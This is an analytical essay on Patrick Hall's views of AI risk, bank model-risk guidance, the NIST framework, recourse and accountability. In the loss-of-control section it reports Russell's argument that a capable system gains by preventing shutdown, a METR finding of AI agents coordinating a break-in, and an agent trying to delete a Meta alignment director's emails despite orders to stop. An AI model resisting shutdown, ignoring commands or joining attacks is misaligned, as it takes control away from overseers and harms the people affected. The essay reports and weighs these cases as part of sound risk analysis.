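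He went further when a listener asked about the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He considered talk of "Skynet", the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, fake and sometimes deceitful, because he thought some of the people behind it wanted to move money away from work on present risks that might slow them down. He said Elon Musk had signed the letter because Tesla needed people to overrate AI, and that OpenAI had signed because it wanted its competitors to slow down. He was wrong about OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had not signed the letter, which asked laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

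Others share his suspicion. In TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, Ottenheimer, a technology executive, calls existential risk "a new form of mysticism" and says AI companies made safety pledges and then abandoned them. But a company's motive for repeating a claim does not make the claim false, just as present risks are real even though Hall profits from working on them.

In written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued for taking loss of control seriously without appealing to films or feelings. His argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or hostile. Russell (2023) starts from what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. The worry is that people often describe their goals poorly. This does little damage when the system is weak, but a very capable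 one may find effective ways of achieving something nobody wanted. Since a system can't achieve its objective once it is switched off, a plan that keeps it running will usually score better than one that lets people stop it.

Hall's better reply is about priorities. In his late 2023 talk, he said he would gladly take a client's money to work on the risk of AI avoiding shutdown, acquiring resources or copying itself, but that doing so would be "a waste of your resources". He defines risk as the likelihood of a bad event multiplied by its cost, and he thinks past behavior is the best guide to the future.

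That formula does not clearly support his argument. A 60% chance of a privacy failure costing $5 million gives an expected loss of $3 million. A one-in-100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion gives an expected loss of $100 million, but if the chance is one in ten million, the expected loss is $1 million, less than that of the privacy failure. The ranking depends on the disaster's probability, which records of past incidents cannot supply because the disaster has never happened. Risk analysts do study such questions. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) examines the extreme case in which a language model takes over the world and kills everyone.

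Hall's advice makes more sense for a single company, which cannot lose more than it owns and so would never pay most of that $10 trillion. But that limit is a reason for governments to fund the work, and he objected to diverting money in general. He also conceded that catastrophes were possible, since a well-made deepfake at the wrong moment "could cause a war". No AI deepfake had done that either, so he accepts that something without precedent can be worth worrying about.

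### The evidence from 2026

In 2024 Hall told The AI Fundamentalists that a large company adopting generative AI should worry about copyright, and "certainly not" about Skynet, instructions for biological weapons or "impossible hacks". He wasn't sure the models were capable of such things.

The best experiment so far on biology supports his position. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners tasks in a real laboratory and randomly chose which of them could use AI. Access to AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the core tasks. However, because the trial tested beginners using mid-2025 models, it cannot show what a trained biologist might do with a current one.

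Hall was half right about hacking. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency found no new techniques, but AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all of them. These are not impossible hacks, and Hall had never denied that criminals would use AI; his list of present dangers in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2023) includes hacking. But ordinary attacks can do great damage in large numbers, so a company that gave copyright a much higher priority would have chosen badly.

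His dismissal of loss of control has held up worst. In 2023 he called it "pretty silly" to imagine that computers would "link themselves together" and do bad things. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that AI agents had coordinated a real break-in. Hall's own database now includes smaller cases, such as a February 2026 incident in which an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta despite her commands to stop.

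These events show that AI agents can act together against people's wishes, which is enough to make the problem a practical one. They fall far short of the end of the world and do not show that it is likely. By Hall's own rule, a company that plans to use such agents should now study these failures. His 2023 advice to leave the subject alone is also hard to reconcile with what he and Burt told clients, that preparing for an incident costs far less than responding to one.

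The two kinds of work also compete less directly than he suggested. A reliable off switch is useful against both a chatbot that insults customers and an agent that ignores instructions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes both loss-of-control assessment and incident response among its research priorities.

Hall has since changed his mind about how well AI works. In Market News with Rodney Lake's *A Conversation with Professor Patrick Hall on Leading AI Strategy in Academia*, he discussed his new post as Chief AI Officer, which the GW School of Business (2025) announced that November. He said universities and government agencies had become skeptical during earlier waves of hype, and that this skepticism was now "a little bit of a detriment" because the technology "actually seems to work pretty well". The interview did not cover catastrophic risk,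 but in 2023 he had dismissed that risk partly because AI was nowhere near as capable as people, and that reason weakens as the systems improve.

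## Accountability, bank model rules and the NIST framework

Organizations that adopt AI need someone to answer for it when it fails. Hall tells them to copy large American banks, which have had to control their models for decades. He told Fiddler AI in 2023 that his advice on risk management was "all in one document", the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance SR 11-7. On Practical AI, he called the roughly 20-page document a "masterful treatise".

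### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The document is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies wanted banks to manage the risk from a model like any other risk. A model can do damage if it contains an error, or if it is sound but someone uses it for the wrong purpose. For example, a lender might score small businesses with a formula built for credit card customers.

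The main safeguard is "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who understand the model and can get it changed. The agencies thought this required incentives, competence and influence. Validators, who check the models, may be too lenient if the developer decides their bonuses. They will miss errors if they cannot follow the mathematics, and the bank will ignore the errors they do find if they have no influence there.

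Validators were supposed to check whether a model's design made sense, whether it still worked as conditions changed, and how its predictions compared with what happened. The bank was to review every model at least once a year and keep a list of all its models, naming the people responsible for building and checking each one. It was also to study how often staff overrode a model's output, since frequent overrides suggest a problem with the model. The documentation had to be clear enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked and where it might fail.

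### Whether one executive should answer for everything

Hall's first piece of advice is to put one person in charge of AI risk. At the largest banks, he said, this executive has a big staff and budget, works outside the technology department and reports to the board's risk committee. Only the board can hire or fire them. At other organizations, he keeps meeting directors of responsible AI who have no staff or budget and report to a boss in technology, which he said "doesn't do anything".

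He also wants validators to have the same skill and standing as developers. Checking models is tedious, so a company has to pay people properly to do it. Staff need written rules and training in them. Organizations can't afford to manage every risk, so they should spend their money on the largest ones first.

SR 11-7 includes most of this, but not the single executive. The agencies allowed banks to assign risk controls to "individuals, committees, or a combination of the two". They said separate reporting lines could support independence, but that independence should be judged by actions and outcomes. Hall first called the single executive a "tradition" at large banks, which is more accurate than his later remark that everything was in the document.

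The document also divides accountability among several groups, whereas in Hall's version one risk executive has "all of the accountability". The business unit that uses a model answers for its performance, separate staff can restrict its use, internal auditors check that both are doing their jobs, and the board is ultimately responsible. If only the risk executive were accountable, the manager who profits from a loan model could treat its failures as someone else's problem. Responsibility is still specific under the banks' arrangement, because each group has its own job and the bank keeps a list of names.

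Hall's account of pay is harder to defend. He said the executive gets big bonuses when the models work well and may be fired when they don't. But a risk officer paid this way gains from approving a profitable model and has less reason to look for faults in it afterwards. The agencies wanted validators to have no stake in whether a model passed, and suggested tying their pay to the quality of their reviews.

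### The rules that replaced SR 11-7

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A hospital or a software company can still use SR 11-7 as a manual, since it never applied to them, but Hall can no longer cite it as what regulators expect of banks.

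The new guidance, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, keeps effective challenge and still treats naming the people responsible for each key activity as sound practice. The quality of validation now depends on rigor "rather than on organizational structure", which gives even less support to Hall's insistence on reporting lines. The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk to "adverse financial consequences". The 2011 definition covered adverse consequences of any kind, including damage to a bank's reputation. The narrower definition poorly fits the harms Hall worries about, because a bank may lose very little when it wrongly refuses a good customer.

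Examiners will not criticize a bank for departing from the new guidance, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or broken laws. In 2023 Hall had said that regulators "would have a lot of questions" for a large bank that did not follow the custom of having a single risk executive. Other pressures on banks have eased too. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve removed reputational risk from its bank examinations, according to a notice on the cover letter to SR 11-7, its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). After a rule change in August 2026, the OCC (2026) told examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation, the habits that Hall wants technology companies to learn from banks.

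The April guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The OCC said in a notice from the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that regulators would soon ask for information about how banks use such systems. In November the OCC published a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the term a recent executive order introduced for AI.

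In its framework, the OCC (2026) makes the useful suggestion that banks prioritize risks by what could happen if a system failed and how much authority it has, with less weight on how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents. The agency is cautious about accountability. It says a bank's board and senior managers "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use, but doesn't require them to, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An opinion piece in American Banker is closer to Hall's view. Its test is whether a bank could immediately name the person, rather than the committee or function, accountable for each AI agent in its critical work.

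### Why people need a way to appeal

A named executive gives the board someone to call, but doesn't directly help a person refused on the basis of a model's output. For that person, Hall recommends recourse, a workable way to find out why a decision was made and to appeal it. He described recourse to Fiddler AI as the "point of the spear" in AI accountability. The person should be able to challenge the reasoning or the data and get an answer in reasonable time.

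In 2020, Hall said the main fault of both Britain's A-level grades and the COMPAS tool was that people could not appeal. The A-level case mostly supports his view that opacity was not the problem, because England's exam regulator, Ofqual, published a technical report of more than 300 pages explaining how its grading formula worked. Ofqual used the formula because the pandemic had cancelled the exams that decide university places. For most classes, the formula combined teachers' rankings of their students with the school's past results. A brilliant student at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade was therefore unlikely to get one. The formula lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed.

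Better appeals would not have been enough. England awarded roughly 700,000 A-level grades that summer, and 39% of them would have been more than 270,000 possible appeals in the few weeks before university courses began. It is also hard to see what students could have argued, since they had taken no exams and the formula had worked as designed. The government solved the problem by abandoning the formula and letting students keep their teachers' grades where those were higher. By Hall's standards, the basic fault was poor construct validity, because a school's past results do not measure what a particular student knows.

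COMPAS fits his explanation less well. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, did appeal after a judge considered his COMPAS score at sentencing. He argued that he could not challenge the score properly because the tool's maker kept its formula secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld his sentence but required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limits. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who had been denied parole, found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form but could not show how much it had affected his score. Even if the officials using COMPAS understood it, as Hall believed, these men did not, which made the result much harder for them to contest.

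Recourse therefore depends on explanation more than Hall's 2020 answer suggests. If COMPAS had been a short published formula, Rodríguez could have corrected the answer and worked out his new score. Hall seems to have accepted this by 2023, when he told Fiddler AI, a company that sells explanation tools, that recourse was "all about explainability".

### The NIST framework and its critics

For companies outside banking, Hall recommends the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a lender wants to use a new credit model. To govern it, the lender writes policies and decides who is responsible for what. It then maps the risks by working out what the model is for and whom it could hurt. Next it measures them, for example by testing how often the model is wrong and whether it treats women worse than men. Finally, it manages the risks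 by fixing the worst problems first, or by switching the model off. The lender continues governing throughout and repeats the other steps as the model or the lender's customers change.

The framework also recommends giving affected people a way to appeal. Hall told The AI Fundamentalists in 2024 that it calls for explainable models too, which slightly overstates it. NIST lists explainability among several qualities of trustworthy AI, accepts that explainability may conflict with accuracy or privacy, and leaves the choice to the organization.

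Hall trusts NIST because it has nothing to sell and takes public comments seriously. He said its scientists and people like him decide what to do about each comment on "long, boring phone calls". He thinks the staff are better at listening to other people, but not smarter than them.

This is a good reason to prefer NIST's advice to a vendor's brochure, but commercial interests can still influence it. Companies that sell AI or AI governance have the time and motive to comment, while someone refused a loan by an algorithm probably does not. The podcast's hosts work at a governance company, and one of them said the company had contributed to every round of comments. Hall is not an independent judge of the framework either, because he has a NIST grant and a consulting business.

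NIST is also subject to political pressure. In July 2025 the White House's *AI Action Plan* called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. By November 2026, NIST (2026) had adopted the term "Super Intelligence" in a draft report on attacks against AI systems. NIST was still inviting public comments on the draft, until December 18, so the practice Hall admires has continued, but it cannot make the agency independent of the government that runs it.

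Hall expects large banks to find the framework easy, because NIST based much of it on what they already do. Changing their existing processes would be complicated, but they would not need to change much about their models. He expects technology companies to have more trouble, and said many of them seem "allergic" to documenting models, signing their work and making a person answer for the results. He doesn't mind a company moving fast and breaking things when it is choosing ads for phone games, but objects to this in medicine, hiring, elections or critical infrastructure.

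He did not think the framework could change this alone. "There's going to have to be a stick involved," he said, and he expected it to come from the Federal Trade Commission or the Securities and Exchange Commission. Some states have since tried milder pressure. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 can protect a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework.

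It is hard to tell how many companies really use the framework. They do not have to report it, and NIST does not certify them, so a company can say it follows the framework after doing little more than writing a policy. Hall's talks suggest adoption has been slow. In 2023 he taught researchers at FAccT how to use the framework, and two years later at TRAILSCon he discussed why companies struggle to adopt it.

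### Whether governance needs blame

Hall thinks the greatest obstacle is culture, and he gave Google's "blame free" approach to mistakes as an example. He told The AI Fundamentalists that a company does not have real governance "unless someone is blamed when things go wrong". Google's engineers defend the opposite view in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). When they review a failure, they assume everyone acted reasonably on the information they had, and they look for weaknesses in the system. They worry that people who expect punishment will hide their mistakes.

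Aviation, which Hall holds up as a model, addresses this worry in the United States with a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if it involved no crime or accident. NASA removes the names and shares what it learns, so other pilots can avoid the same mistake. Hall wants AI developers to learn from failures in much the same way, which they can't do if the people who know about the failures keep quiet.

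Yet aviation still requires accountability. Federal rules require an airline to name an accountable executive for its safety program and to give employees a confidential way to report hazards. Google's reviews also assign each repair to a particular person. So Hall is wrong that governance is impossible without blame, at least if blame means punishing whoever made the mistake. In the same interview he also made a much milder point, that people should put their names on their work so that when something goes wrong "we know who to call".

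His objection is stronger when the harm falls on outsiders. If Google's email stops working, Google loses money and customers, so it has good reason to find the cause even if it punishes nobody. A lender may hardly notice when its model wrongly refuses 10,000 people, and if it punishes nobody, it is excusing harm done to others. But the lender can protect the engineer who reports the problem and still fire an executive who read the report and did nothing.

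Hall makes the more basic point to his students with an exam question that asks who is actually responsible if everyone is responsible. The answer is no one. An experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), offers some support. Students talked over an intercom until one of the other speakers, who was in fact a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané explained this as diffusion of responsibility, since each student in a larger group could assume that somebody else would act.

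The comparison with companies is limited because the students were strangers in an emergency and nobody had given them jobs to do. The experiment also does not settle the argument about blame. Darley and Latané thought that people in a group feel less responsible, but also that they expect to share any blame for doing nothing. A company can strengthen people's sense of responsibility without threatening anyone by following Hall's advice to write the rules down, provided they state who has to act when a model fails.
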